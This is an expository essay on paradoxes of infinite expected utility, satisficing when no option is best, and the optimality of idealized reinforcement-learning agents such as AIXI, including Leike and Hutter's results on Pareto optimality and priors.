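Russell and Isaacs reach a similar conclusion by asking what Lin would do when new information arrives. She owns ticket A for a St Petersburg gamble. A stranger offers her $100 and ticket B, for an identical gamble on a different coin, in exchange for ticket A. The trip to make the swap costs $50, so Lin expects to gain overall and sets off.

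At the stranger's door, she learns that coin B landed heads on the fourth toss. Ticket B is worth $16, so swapping would give her $116. Ticket A is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home, having spent $50 for nothing. She could have foreseen before she left that she would keep ticket A whatever the result for coin B.

If she does foresee it, she stays at home. But Russell and Isaacs describe another offer, for a Lin who plans ahead. The stranger will visit her, reveal the result of coin A, and offer her ticket B in exchange for ticket A and $100. She can pay $50 to avoid the meeting. She would accept the swap once she knew the result of A, however good, but before she knows it she considers swapping worse than keeping A and losing $50. So she pays to avoid the information, although she could have met the stranger, refused the swap and kept her money.

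The premise that Lin violates is the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Divide the possible states into a finite or endless list of events, each with positive probability. If she considers B at least as good as A given each event, she should consider it at least as good overall. If she also strictly prefers B given at least one of them, she should strictly prefer it overall. The contradiction takes three steps:

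1. Given that coin A first lands heads on toss n, ticket A is worth 2ⁿ dollars and ticket B is worth more. This holds for every n, so Lin should prefer B.
2. Given that coin B first lands heads on toss n, she prefers A by the same reasoning. So she should prefer A.
3. She can't do both.

Savage's sure thing principle is the same condition for finite lists of events. Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for accepting his version support the version for countable lists equally well. People who violate either version can end up following a plan that is sure to turn out worse than another, paying to avoid information, or rejecting advice from a friend who shares their values and knows more.

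Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne hold that an agent can reach a bad result through infinitely many decisions without being irrational. Russell and Isaacs reply that Lin's case is different. In some infinite problems, every plan can be improved on, so choosing an inferior plan is hardly a fault. But Lin could have stayed at home, which was a perfectly good plan. Arntzenius and colleagues also argue that nobody can blame Lin for her later self's choices. But if that excuses her, it equally excuses people who violate Savage's principle in finite cases.

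A defender of Lin could limit the sure thing principle to gambles that are no better than their best possible result. This excludes the St Petersburg gamble, which is better than any amount it can pay, so every result disappoints Lin. The restriction blocks the contradiction, but Lin will still pay for the trip.

### What each escape gives up

Most proposals for dealing with these games avoid the contradictions by rejecting a premise.

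| Proposal | Premise rejected in Christiano's first result | Premise rejected in Russell and Isaacs's |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded utility | Unbounded utilities | Lin's valuation of money |
| Rules that rank only some gambles | Dominance | The Countable Sure Thing Principle |
| Infinite values with finer arithmetic | None, so the contradiction remains | None, so the contradiction remains |
| Ignoring tiny probabilities | Dominance, even with finitely many prizes | Expected value, even with finitely many prizes |
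| Excluding the gambles | That preferences cover every lottery | That anyone could offer the tickets |

Finer infinite values are still useful against Hájek's objection to Pascal, which does not depend on an endless series of improving prizes.

### The case for and against bounded utility

If utility is bounded, every gamble has a finite expectation. Suppose prizes in the St Petersburg game stop growing at 2³⁰, a little over a billion. The first 30 tosses contribute 1 each to the expectation and all later tosses together contribute 1, so the gamble has an expected value of 31.

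That practical advantage does not show that people with unbounded utilities are making a mistake. Savage's axioms do imply that utility is bounded, but the LessWrong post *Utility need not be bounded* proposes altered axioms that allow unbounded utility and exclude games like the alternating one from the start. The choice of axioms therefore needs its own defence.

Russell and Isaacs find most arguments for a bound on utility unconvincing. Some theorists say that real people have bounded utilities, but this is hard to establish, and a theory of rationality should cover people who could exist as well as those who do. Others appeal to the feeling that it is absurd to give up a great deal for a tiny chance of a huge prize. Russell and Isaacs distrust such feelings because people are bad at judging large numbers. In one experiment, people asked about saving 20,000 birds were willing to pay no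 more than people asked about saving 2,000.

Contradictions like Lin's are a better argument for bounding utility, because a bound prevents them. But a bound has strange consequences for how people value their own future. Vann McGee, who argued for bounded utility in 1999, noted that a person would have to give up a thousand years of complete happiness for a Snickers bar today if those years started late enough. Russell and Isaacs point out that this assumes the bar adds the same utility however happy the person's future will be.

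An example from Arntzenius and colleagues avoids that assumption. Their Methuselah would give up a certain $1 for any chance above zero, however small, of living extra years, if the number of years is large enough. This preference rules out an upper limit on the utility of a lifespan. If $1 added 1 to his utility and no lifespan could add more than a million, he would have to prefer the dollar to a one-in-two-million chance of any lifespan. His preference seems reasonable, but it lets someone construct a lottery over lifespans for which he would stake any finite number of years. Russell and Isaacs say they don't know what to conclude from this.

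Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* describes further drawbacks of timidity, their term for passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a slight increase in risk. Bounded utility leads to timidity near the bound. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 100 and someone is at 99. She should refuse a gamble with a 98% chance of any improvement, however large, and a 2% chance of dropping to 0, because its expected utility is at most 98.

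They also point out that timid theories can make a choice depend on distant events that the choice cannot affect. Suppose a planner's utility is W/(100 + W), where W is the total welfare in the universe. She can add 10 units of welfare for certain, or take an even chance of adding 22 or nothing.

| Welfare elsewhere | Utility of adding 10 for certain | Expected utility of the gamble | Better option |
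|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0909 | 0.0902 | Add 10 for certain |
| 1,000 | 0.90991 | 0.90998 | Gamble |

She would need to know how well things are going in distant galaxies before deciding what to do on Earth.

### Rules that rank only some gambles

The Petrograd game is plainly better than the St Petersburg game because it pays 1 more in every state. Colyvan's relative expected utility can rank the two games without assigning a value to either. It multiplies the difference between two gambles' payoffs in each state by the state's probability and adds the results. The Petrograd game is therefore better by 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The Altadena game is likewise better than the Pasadena game by 1. With finitely many states, the rule agrees with expected utility.

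The rule does not help with the choice between playing the Pasadena game and walking away. The differences in payoff are the Pasadena payoffs themselves, and their sum still depends on the order in which they are added, so both options are maximal and neither is best. The rule also cannot compare Lin's two tickets, because the differences between payoffs on independent coins have no definite sum.

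According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Meacham's difference minimizing theory sorts each gamble's consequences from worst to best before comparing them. Tickets A and B are equally good under this theory because they offer the same prizes with the same chances. But this makes B with an extra $50 better than A, while A is better than a guaranteed $116. Someone who follows the theory will pay for the trip to collect B and, like Lin, come home with A.

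The expected utility of the Pasadena game is undefined, but Kenny Easwaran proposes a value for a single game based on repeated play. If someone plays often enough, her average winnings per game will very probably be close to 0.69, which Easwaran calls the weak expectation. In *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, Alexander (2011) replies that for a modified version of the game, the weak expectation may be a very poor guide to the value of playing once, because the average emerges only over a great many games.

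### Finer infinite values

In Pascal's wager, wagering for God outright ties with tossing a coin to decide whether to wager, because half of infinity is still infinity. Hyperreal and surreal numbers, which extend the real numbers, do not follow this rule. If wagering outright has expected utility ω, a positive infinite hyperreal number, then tossing a coin first has expected utility of about ω/2, which is smaller, so wagering outright is better.

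Paul Bartha gets a similar result by comparing options two at a time against a common baseline. If the baseline Z is an ordinary life and A is wagering for God, an even chance of A or Z has half the relative utility of A, even if A is infinitely better than Z.

Another method uses lexicographic preferences, like those over the unit square. Russell and Isaacs describe Maggie, for whom a trip to the aquarium is infinitely better than a trip to the park. She ranks gambles by their chances of the aquarium and considers the park only to break ties. Maggie's preferences violate the Archimedean axiom, which rules out infinitely better options, but they are complete and satisfy both versions of the sure thing principle.

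Russell and Isaacs prove that this approach can be extended a long way. Their main theorem says that complete and transitive preferences satisfy a countable version of the independence axiom exactly when they can be represented by lists of bounded utilities, possibly infinitely long, compared lexicographically. The theorem also implies that preferences satisfying the axiom never contain an endless series of options, each at least twice as good as the last relative to a fixed baseline. A person may therefore value today's happiness infinitely more than tomorrow's, tomorrow's infinitely more than the next day's, and so on forever, but she may not value each day's happiness infinitely more than that of the day before. Russell and Isaacs say that they found this result surprising and have no hope of supporting it by intuition.

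Their argument explains why the St Petersburg gamble cannot be on such a scale:

1. Suppose X is better than each of its possible results, and she replaces every result with a fresh chance at X.
2. She prefers each replacement, so by countable independence she prefers the new gamble to X.
3. The new gamble offers the same results with the same chances as X, so she prefers X to itself.

Infinite values also make people care too much about very small chances. Maggie would take a one-in-a-billion chance of the aquarium over a certain trip to the park. Pascal's gambler should likewise give up every earthly good to raise her chance of eternal life by any amount. There may now be a single best option, but which one it is depends on comparing tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) recommends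 that AI systems have utilities that violate the Archimedean axiom.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

A person could treat any chance below one in a million as zero. In the St Petersburg game, she would then count only the first 19 tosses and value the gamble at 19. Pascal's wager would also fail for anyone who put the chance of God's existence below that threshold.

The threshold can reverse her preferences when one gamble is part of another. Suppose she prefers a 1 in 2,000 chance of $1 million to $5 for certain. Now suppose she chooses in advance and receives what she chose only if she wins a draw with a 1 in 1,000 chance. Her overall chance of the million is 1 in 2 million, which she ignores, so she chooses the $5. If she then wins the draw, she will wish she had chosen differently. Christiano finds such reversals much less appealing than bounded utility, because they violate dominance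 even when there are only finitely many outcomes.

The rule also depends on how finely she describes the outcomes. If a lottery has ten million tickets and each wins a different holiday, every particular holiday has a negligible chance, even though she is certain to win one. She would need to limit which differences count, just as the swapper did.

The opposite policy is to let tiny chances count in full. Philosophers call this fanaticism. It holds that for any modest benefit and any chance above zero, some good is large enough that the chance of getting it is better than getting the benefit for certain. *Why I'm a fanatic*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that transitivity and some plausible dominance principles lead to fanaticism, and dismisses the St Petersburg results as mathematical oddities. Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, lists vulnerability to money pumps among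 the arguments against it. Lin's trip makes it hard to dismiss the infinite cases, because she only learned the answer to a question with infinitely many possible answers. Russell and Isaacs consider such questions entirely normal. For example, someone about to look out of a window has no finite list of everything she might see.

### Excluding the gambles

Several commenters on Christiano's post wanted to keep unbounded utilities and restrict the gambles instead. Expectations remain finite if very good and very bad outcomes are unlikely enough. For example, if the outcomes have utilities 2, 4, 8, ... and probabilities proportional to 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on, each term of the expectation is half the previous one.

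This works if the person's actual beliefs have that shape, but Christiano says that his do not. His uncertainty about how many happy people the universe contains resembles a St Petersburg gamble, because the probabilities he gives to larger populations do not shrink fast enough for the sum to converge. Changing his beliefs just to make it converge would be like making up an oven capacity for the baker.

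A stricter proposal allows only gambles with finitely many outcomes. Christiano doubts that someone can accept this restriction and still have unbounded utilities in any interesting sense. Even if she could face infinitely many different decisions, each with finitely many outcomes, her parents would have faced a gamble over all of those outcomes when they decided how to raise her.

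## Choosing when no option is best

The philosopher John Pollock asked in 1983 when to drink a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving forever. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints the question. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, adds that the owner is immortal and that waiting one more day is always worth it, all things considered. Suppose the wine has utility t if the owner drinks it on day t, and no utility if he never does. No day is best, because the next day is always better.

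In the number-choosing game, the player names a finite number and values the outcome at that number, so the player has the same problem. Both examples describe the options and preferences fully, so nobody can solve them by pointing to an error in the description, but the owner and the player still have to act.

One way to test advice for problems with no best option is to ask what it implies about a player who names 1. She seems to have made a mistake, since she could have named a billion with no extra effort, and good advice should explain what the mistake was.

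### Perfect rationality

casebash defines a perfectly rational agent as one that maximizes utility, and concludes that no such agent can exist in this game. A player who names x + 1 is more rational than one who names x, so there is an endless series of ever more rational players with nobody at the top.

Most objections in the comments are to the definition. The commenter dxu thinks it begs the question, because there can be no utility maximizer where there is no maximum. Another, Viliam, grants that perfect rationality is impossible if it means solving problems that have no solution. casebash replies that the player could have named any of the higher numbers, whereas someone asked to make a word out of the letters Q and K has no way to do it.

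The reply is right that whatever number the player names, she could have named a higher one. But to be perfect by casebash's definition, she would have had to name the highest number, which does not exist.

The commenter gjm suggests keeping casebash's ranking and dropping his definition. One action can be more rational than another even if none is most rational. By this ranking, a player who names 1 clearly does worse than someone who names a billion. But she can't use the ranking to decide where to stop, because a billion is worse than a billion and one in the same way.

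### Reporting that there is no solution

Vaniver, who brought up linear programming in the thread, thinks the right response to some problems is to mark them unsolvable, give the reason, and move on. This is the correct response to "Which number is best?"

Silver_Swift objects that a player who has worked this out still has to name a number. Richard Kennaway answers that she does not, because the situation is not real. He says that supposing it were real just repeats the question she has declared unsolved. TheMajor adds that it would take infinite evidence to convince anyone that the offer was sincere.

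These are good reasons not to worry about meeting such a game, but they don't help the player in the example, who is already in one and knows the rules. Casebash separates the question of whether the problem has a solution from the question of what she will do. She should answer no to the first, but she needs another answer for the second.

Reporting "no solution" is also one of her options, and it has a value. If she writes it where the rules require a number, she presumably receives nothing, which is worse than naming 1. If she reports it and then names 1, Vaniver's advice gives no reason to criticize her.

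### Picking a day for the wine

Schmidtz thinks a rational owner would drink the wine at some point. The owner might decide to drink it by the end of the year and then pick New Year's Eve. He could not justify choosing that day over the next. But he also faces a broader choice between picking some day and never deciding, and picking a day is the best option in that choice.

This explains why never drinking the wine is a mistake, but not which day to pick. "Pick some day" has no definite value until the owner settles on a day. It is worth 1 if he would pick the first day and 1,000 if he would pick the thousandth. The player who names 1 has also picked something, so by this standard she has done nothing wrong.

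Setting a deadline does not solve the problem either. Schmidtz points out that people often limit their own options for good reasons. Someone looking for a house may give herself a month because she has other things to do. In Pollock's example, the owner has no competing goal that would make an earlier deadline better. A deadline at the end of next year would give him better wine than one at the end of this year, so choosing a deadline is as arbitrary as choosing a day.

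### Satisficing

To satisfice is to choose an option because it is good enough. The term comes from Herbert Simon's work in economics. Schmidtz treats satisficing as a rule for ending a search. A shopper buys the first acceptable toothpaste because it isn't worth the trouble to find a better one or to calculate exactly when to stop looking. The player has no use for this rule, since she already knows all her options and can name any of them without effort.

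In *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, Slote (1985) makes the bolder claim that it can be rational to choose a good enough option over a better one even when both are freely available. In one of his examples, the hero of a fairy tale has a single wish and asks for enough money for his family to live comfortably. He is not afraid of offending whoever grants the wish, or of being spoiled by riches. He admits that more money would make him better off, but he has no interest in it.

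Philip Pettit objected that the hero has a reason to choose moderate wealth but no reason to choose it over great wealth. Slote answered that people can rationally take one of two options without a reason to prefer it, as the case of Buridan's ass shows. He added that the hero does have a reason to prefer moderate wealth, because great wealth is far more than he needs.

Schmidtz sides with Pettit. Suppose a seller receives two firm offers for her house, $200,000 and $210,000, and prefers the larger. Both are satisfactory, so being satisfactory cannot be a reason to take the smaller one over the larger. Slote accepts that a moderate person may take the higher of two firm offers, partly because in ordinary life she can never be sure she won't need the extra money.

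Slote says that a satisficer needs a reasonable sense of what is enough, and this has to be a judgement about outcomes. By his standard, the player who names 1 goes wrong if the outcome leaves her with less than enough. A sequel by casebash, *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality*, shows why no fixed number always counts as enough. Suppose the player loses a million units of utility before the game begins. If she then names 999, she ends up at −999,001, which could be a horrible fate.

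Jitendranath objects in *Optimization and Beyond* that there is no non-arbitrary way to set the threshold, and casebash says the same of "reasonably large" numbers. But a blurred threshold can still have clear cases on both sides. If the fairy-tale hero had wished for one night's lodging, he would plainly have asked for too little, even though nobody can say exactly how much is enough.

A more serious problem is that the hero's preferences differ from those of the player in the number-choosing game. Slote distinguishes what is good for a person from what the person wants. The numbers in the game measure how much the player values each outcome, so she wants every increase. If the hero cares about nothing beyond a comfortable life, his utilities stop rising there, and every wish that secures such a life is a best option. His moderation therefore does not show that the player may ignore her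 own preferences.

Satisficing is also less attractive when other people receive the payoff, because having enough oneself does not justify giving them less than one could. In the sequel, casebash imagines a player who names a number that determines how much suffering she relieves. She names an enormous number, and the gamemaker then takes her to a planet where people are being tortured. She would have saved them if she had added a million to her number.

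### Rational dilemmas and permissible choices

According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2019), standard rules of choice come into conflict with other plausible principles when there are infinitely many options. In this game, three claims conflict:

- In every decision, at least one option is permissible.
- It is never permissible to choose an option while knowing that a better one is available.
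- Whatever number the player names, she knows that a better one is available.

The rules of the game guarantee the last claim, so one of the others has to go.

The philosopher Roy Sorensen rejects the claim that some option is always permissible. In *How to Think About Satisficing*, Tucker describes Sorensen's view using a genie who offers a person any degree of well-being she likes. Sorensen holds that because no option is best, whatever she chooses is irrational. She is in a rational dilemma, where every choice is open to criticism.

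This view keeps the simple rule against knowingly taking less than one could have. It implies that a player who names 1 is irrational, but so is one who names a billion, and neither could have avoided this by choosing more carefully. A defender can add gjm's ranking and say that 1 is the more irrational choice. The player can then make a less irrational choice, but still has no rational one.

Tucker lists Pollock, Schmidtz, Slote and Bruce Langtry among those who allow the person to choose some arbitrarily high degree of well-being. They give up the rule against choosing an option when a better one is available. In their favour, it seems unfair to blame the player for naming a number she could have improved on, since she could have improved on any number. But the same excuse would apply if she named 1, so "arbitrarily high" has to be defined in a way that excludes that choice.

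A weak rule against choosing the worst option is not enough to guide a choice when no option is best. If the player may name any positive whole number, 1 is the worst option, so the rule excludes it. But then 2 is the worst remaining option, and applying the rule repeatedly excludes every number.

Tucker offers a way to decide which options are good enough. A reason can justify a choice, which makes it appropriate unless other reasons count strongly enough against it. A reason can also require a choice, which makes the alternatives inappropriate unless other reasons support them. He suggests that defenders of satisficing should say that the benefits a person needs to flourish both justify and require a choice, while further benefits only justify it. On this view, someone who can have 9 million units of well-being or 9 million and 1 may take either. The player may stop at any number that lets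 her flourish, but may not name 1 if that is too little for her to flourish. Tucker doesn't claim to have proved this, and he thinks there is currently no good argument for or against satisficing.

Permitting the player to stop raises a problem. According to the sequel, someone offered only 999 or a million would be irrational to take 999, which raises the question of how adding options could make that choice rational. If 999 is permissible only because no number is best, then adding options does make it rational. Tucker's proposal avoids this result if 999 is enough to flourish, but then it also permits taking 999 when a million is the only alternative.

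Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, raises a related objection to moral theories that count an act as right if its results are good enough. He argues that they let people bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. Suppose a clerk in the number-choosing game is about to enter a billion for the player, but the player intervenes and enters 1,000, which is enough. A rule that requires only a good enough result permits this, although it looks like sabotage.

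Advice to choose an "arbitrarily high" option is also dangerous when higher options carry more risk. In another of casebash's games, a player starts with 100 units of utility and decides how many times to toss a coin. Each head triples her utility, and a single tail reduces it to zero. One more toss always raises her expected utility but, as with the trustee's later spending dates, it also makes her more likely to end up with nothing. A plan of ten tosses has an expected utility of about 5,767, but only a 1 in 1,024 chance of leaving her with anything. A player who thinks 100 is enough can keep it by not tossing.

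### What the right to play is worth

A player who adopts a stopping point behaves oddly when she has to pay to play. If she always names 1,000, she will refuse to pay 5,000 to play, although she could pay it and name 10,000. In the sequel, Casebash considers players who let the price P affect the number they name.

| Price | Gain if she names 1,000 | Gain if she names P + 1,000 | Gain if she names 2P |
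|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 5,000 | −4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The player in the third column does not care how much she pays. The player in the last column does better the more she pays, so she would pay the seller to raise the price.

A trader can exploit the player in the third column. He buys back her right to play for one unit more than the number she was going to name, then sells it back to her for a billion more than that number. She accepts both offers because each leaves her better off if she goes on to play. She can recover her money by naming a larger number once the trading ends, but if it never ends, she loses almost a billion in every round and never names anything.

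### Near-best choice

An option is near-best, to within a tolerance ε, if no other option is better by more than ε. When utilities have a finite supremum, the near-best options are those with

U(x) ≥ sup U − ε.

For any ε above zero, at least one option meets this condition. If none did, sup U − ε would be an upper bound smaller than the least upper bound, which is impossible.

In the version where the number must be below 100, the supremum is 100. With a tolerance of 0.01, any number from 99.99 up is near-best, because switching to another number would gain the player less than 0.01. A player who names 1 gives up almost 99, so by this standard we can say both that she made a mistake and how large it was.

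The player still has to choose a tolerance, but she can do so by thinking about lotteries. A gain of 0.01 is worth the same to her as a 1 in 10,000 chance of moving from 0 to 100. If she wouldn't make the slightest effort for that chance, 99.99 is near enough; otherwise, she can use a smaller tolerance.

In the unbounded version, no tolerance makes any number good enough. Suppose she names x and is willing to lose up to ε. She could have named x + 2ε, which is better by more than ε, however large ε is. A percentage does not help either, because for any positive x she could have named any larger multiple of x.

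She could not fix this by switching to the opening section's scale, x/(1 + x). That scale has a supremum of 1, but so do many other scales that keep the same ranking.

| Utility of naming x | Smallest number within 0.01 of the supremum |
|---|---|
| x/(1,000,000 + x) | 99,000,000 |
| x/(1 + x) | 99 |
| 99x/(1 + 99x) | 1 |

On the last scale even 1 is near-best, so the player cannot determine from a ranking alone which numbers are near-best. If the differences between her utilities are meaningful, she cannot switch scales, and the original scale has no supremum.

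Whether the owner of the wine has a near-best day to drink it depends on how the wine improves. If its utility on day t is t, no day is near-best. If its utility is 100t/(t + 1), it approaches 100, and he should wait until day 9,999, about 27 years, because every day from then on is within 0.01 of that limit.

### Adding a missing cost

The game would have a best option if larger numbers cost more to name. Suppose each unit named multiplies the payoff by 0.99, so that naming a whole number x yields x · 0.99ˣ. Moving from x to x + 1 then multiplies the payoff by

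0.99 · (x + 1)/x.

This factor is above 1 when x is less than 99, exactly 1 when x is 99, and below 1 after that. The payoff therefore rises until x reaches 99, stays the same at x = 100, and then falls.

| Number named | Payoff with no cost | Payoff with factor 0.99 | Payoff with factor 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 99 | 99 | **36.6** | 89.7 |
| 100 | 100 | **36.6** | 90.5 |
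| 999 | 999 | 0.04 | **368** |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.04 | **368** |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | Almost 0 | 0.45 |

With a factor of 0.99, 99 and 100 tie as the best numbers. With 0.999, 999 and 1,000 tie. In general, a factor of 1 − 1/n makes n − 1 and n tie, so the choice of factor determines which numbers are best. With a factor of 0.5, the best numbers are 1 and 2, so a player who names 1 makes no mistake.

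Like the capacity of the baker's oven, the cost therefore has to come from the situation. Casebash grants that in the actual universe a speaker would have to balance a larger number against the risk of dying before she finishes it. But the time it takes to say a number depends on how many digits it has, not on how many units. Suppose she has a 1% chance of dying during each digit. If she plans to say "nine" n times, her expected payoff is

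(10ⁿ − 1) · 0.99ⁿ.

Each further nine multiplies this by about 9.9, so the realistic cost, unlike the convenient one, still leaves no best number.

A limit on her lifespan does guarantee a best option, because it leaves her finitely many strings of digits to choose from. If she can say two digits a second and is certain to die within a century, she can finish at most about 6 billion digits. If each digit carries a 1% risk of death, her best plan is to keep saying "nine" until the century ends, although she will almost certainly die long before then. Disliking this plan would be a reason for her to reconsider her utilities rather than assume a larger risk.

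The wine's owner might also have left a risk out of the problem. Suppose the wine's utility on day t is t, but the bottle has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking each day. Days 9,999 and 10,000 then tie as the best days to drink it. He can check his estimate of the risk against how often bottles break in cellars like his.

### Repairing the problem or relaxing the demand

Someone who finds that a problem has no best option can respond in the following order.

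1. Check the choice set against what the agent can actually do. If the description includes options she does not have, or omits ones she does, correct it.
2. Check the utilities and probabilities against what she cares about and the risks she faces. If there is a cost, a danger or a point beyond which she wants no more, add it at the size the evidence supports.
3. If the description is accurate, stop looking for a best option. If utilities have a finite supremum and their differences are meaningful, choose a near-best option. Otherwise, rule out the options that leave her with less than she needs and pick one of the rest, without claiming that it is optimal.

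In the first two steps, she must make only corrections she would accept even if they led to an unwelcome answer or left the problem without an optimum. For example, the 1% risk at each digit belongs in the speaker's problem even though it does not give her a best number.

| Problem | What to change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A mortal speaks the number aloud | The choice set | A best number exists, because she can finish only so many digits |
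| The hero wants a comfortable life and nothing more | The utilities | Every wish that secures such a life is best |
| The bottle of wine may break | The probabilities | Days 9,999 and 10,000 tie as best |
| The player must stay below 100 | The demand for a best option | Any number from 99.99 up, if a loss of 0.01 does not matter to her |
| The player may name any finite number | The demand for a best option | Any number that gives her enough, with no claim that it is best |

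The last row assumes that some amount is enough. If every unit relieves someone's suffering and the total amount of suffering has no known limit, the player cannot identify a number that meets everyone's needs. She can see that 1 is a terrible choice and that a billion is better, but she cannot use the rule to decide where to stop.

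## Optimal policies and optimal agents

A claim about what "the optimal agent" would do presupposes a set of policies, a class of environments the agent might face, and a way of ranking policies across those environments. A list of options and a ranking of outcomes are not enough, because the agent acts many times and may not know which environment it is in.

Suppose a robot must go through one of two doors. In environment L, the left door leads to a reward of 1 and the right door to nothing. In environment R, the rewards are swapped.

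| How the environments count | Optimal policies |
|---|---|
| Only L counts | Go left |
| L has probability 0.7 and R has 0.3 | Go left |
| Each policy gets its expected reward in its worse environment | Toss a fair coin |
| One policy beats another only if it does at least as well in both environments and better in one | Go left, go right, or toss any coin |

"The optimal agent would go left" is therefore true by some standards and false by others. By the standard in the last row, every choice is optimal, including going left.

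### When an optimal policy exists

The simplest case is a single known environment, described as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states and a set of actions, and the current state and action determine the reward and the probability of each next state, regardless of how the agent got there. If there are finitely many states and actions, and the agent discounts future rewards by a constant factor below 1, an optimal policy exists. At least one optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state, so it is enough to search policies of this kind, and there are finitely many. With four states and three actions, there are 3⁴ = 81.

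Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, rely on a more general result, in which the environment may respond to the agent's whole history. An optimal policy exists if three conditions hold:

- Rewards lie between 0 and 1.
- At each step there are finitely many actions and finitely many percepts, where a percept is an observation together with a reward.
- The discount weights have a finite sum.

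These conditions let us use the extreme value theorem. Two policies that agree for the first k steps can differ in value only because of later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 and values scaled to run from 0 to 1, everything after step 50 contributes at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. Policies that agree for long enough therefore have nearly equal values, so value is continuous. The set of policies is compact because there are finitely many actions and percepts.

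The guarantee fails if the agent can choose among actions numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and action n pays 1 − 1/n. No action attains the supremum of 1, as in the game with numbers below 100. Discounting does not help, since the problem may involve only one choice. Action 100 pays within 0.01 of the supremum, but it is not optimal.

An agent that does not discount may have no optimal policy, even with only two actions. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an agent that can wait or act at each step. If it first acts at step t, it receives a reward of 1 − 1/t at that step and nothing at any other.

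| Step at which it first acts | Value without discounting | Value with a discount factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.75 | **0.547** |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.525 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.00003 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

Without discounting, this is the trustee's problem again, with a value that rises towards 1 as the agent waits but drops to 0 if it never acts. With discounting, the agent should act at step 4.

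### AIXI

An agent usually has to learn what environment it is in. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an idealized agent for this situation. It considers every computable environment (roughly, every environment a computer program could simulate) and gives more weight to simpler ones.

Let K(ν) be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes environment ν. AIXI gives that environment the weight 2^(−K(ν)). An environment with a 10-bit description therefore counts eight times as much as one with a 13-bit description. If V_ν(π) is the expected discounted reward of policy π in ν, AIXI follows a policy that maximizes

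V(π) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · V_ν(π).

As the agent observes more, it drops environments whose predictions don't match its observations, or gives them less weight. The existence theorem applies to this weighted mixture, so an optimal policy exists, although no program can compute it.

Early papers made strong claims for AIXI. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* expected it to be universally optimal, meaning that no other program could learn or solve problems significantly faster. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) described it as "completely and essentially uniquely defined", unlike frameworks that leave the prior (the set of weights an agent starts with) unspecified.

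The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In theoretical work, a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program, serves as the language. For an agent that only predicts, the choice of machine hardly matters in the long run, because it changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that for AIXI the choice can matter even in the long run.

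### Every policy is Pareto optimal

A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* reports that AIXI is Pareto optimal and treats this as a necessary condition for an optimal agent. Leike and Hutter prove that in the class of all computable environments, every policy meets it:

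1. Suppose policy π is not Pareto optimal. Then some rival does at least as well in every environment and better in one of them.
2. For the rival to do better anywhere, there must be a history, possible under both policies, after which they act differently.
3. Consider an environment that reproduces the percepts in that history and then checks the next action. If the action is the one π takes, the environment pays 1 forever. Otherwise it pays 0 forever.
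4. This environment is computable even if π is not, because a program needs to store only one finite history and one action.
5. In this environment π does better than the rival, which contradicts line 1.

A policy is Pareto optimal if it is maximal when every computable environment counts as a separate criterion, just as space and location are separate criteria for the tenant's flats. Each policy has environments that favour it. For example, a robot that does nothing is Pareto optimal because some environments reward doing nothing.

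The standard is more useful in a smaller class of environments. If the left door always gives some reward and the right door never does, going right is not Pareto optimal. But the class has to exclude the specially built environments in line 3. Those environments are simple enough that the result also holds for the class of environments with finitely many, partly hidden states.

### Priors that decide the answer

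AIXI avoids this problem by averaging each policy's performance over environments, which gives a complete ranking of policies. The quality of the ranking depends on the weights used in the average, and Leike and Hutter construct two bad sets of weights.

Under the indifference prior, every policy is optimal, so the optimum is trivial. Suppose an agent lives for m steps and has two actions, 0 and 1. We change the universal machine so that every program must start with m extra bits, one per step. Each bit determines whether the machine swaps the agent's action at that step before passing it to the simulated environment. Since all m-bit strings have equal weight, each action is as likely to be swapped as not, and the agent's choices make no difference to what it expects to receive.

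The dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow almost any policy its designer chooses. Let π be a computable policy, let ε be a small number such as 0.01, and start from any ordinary AIXI prior.

1. Define a "hell" environment that behaves just as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, it pays 0 forever. Give this environment weight 1/2 and the ordinary prior weight ε/2.
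2. While the agent follows π, both make the same predictions, so no observation changes their relative weights. The agent's probability for hell stays at 1/(1 + ε), or about 0.990.
3. If the agent departs from π, it gets 0 in hell and at most 1 otherwise. Departing is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099.
4. If following π is worth more than 0.01 under the ordinary prior, following it is therefore the only optimal action.

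The agent never tests the threat, so it never learns that the threat is empty. Suppose π predicts a sequence of random-looking bits and gets every third one right, earning a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. AIXI with this prior will keep predicting a third of the bits correctly, although guessing at random would get half of them right. The threat does not deter an agent that cares only about the next reward, because the punishment would come later.

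An observer can fit a utility function to any behaviour, as discussed in an earlier section. An observer can also leave the rewards unchanged and fit a prior instead. Leike and Hutter show that, for an agent with a finite lifetime, every policy is the policy of an AIXI agent with some prior.

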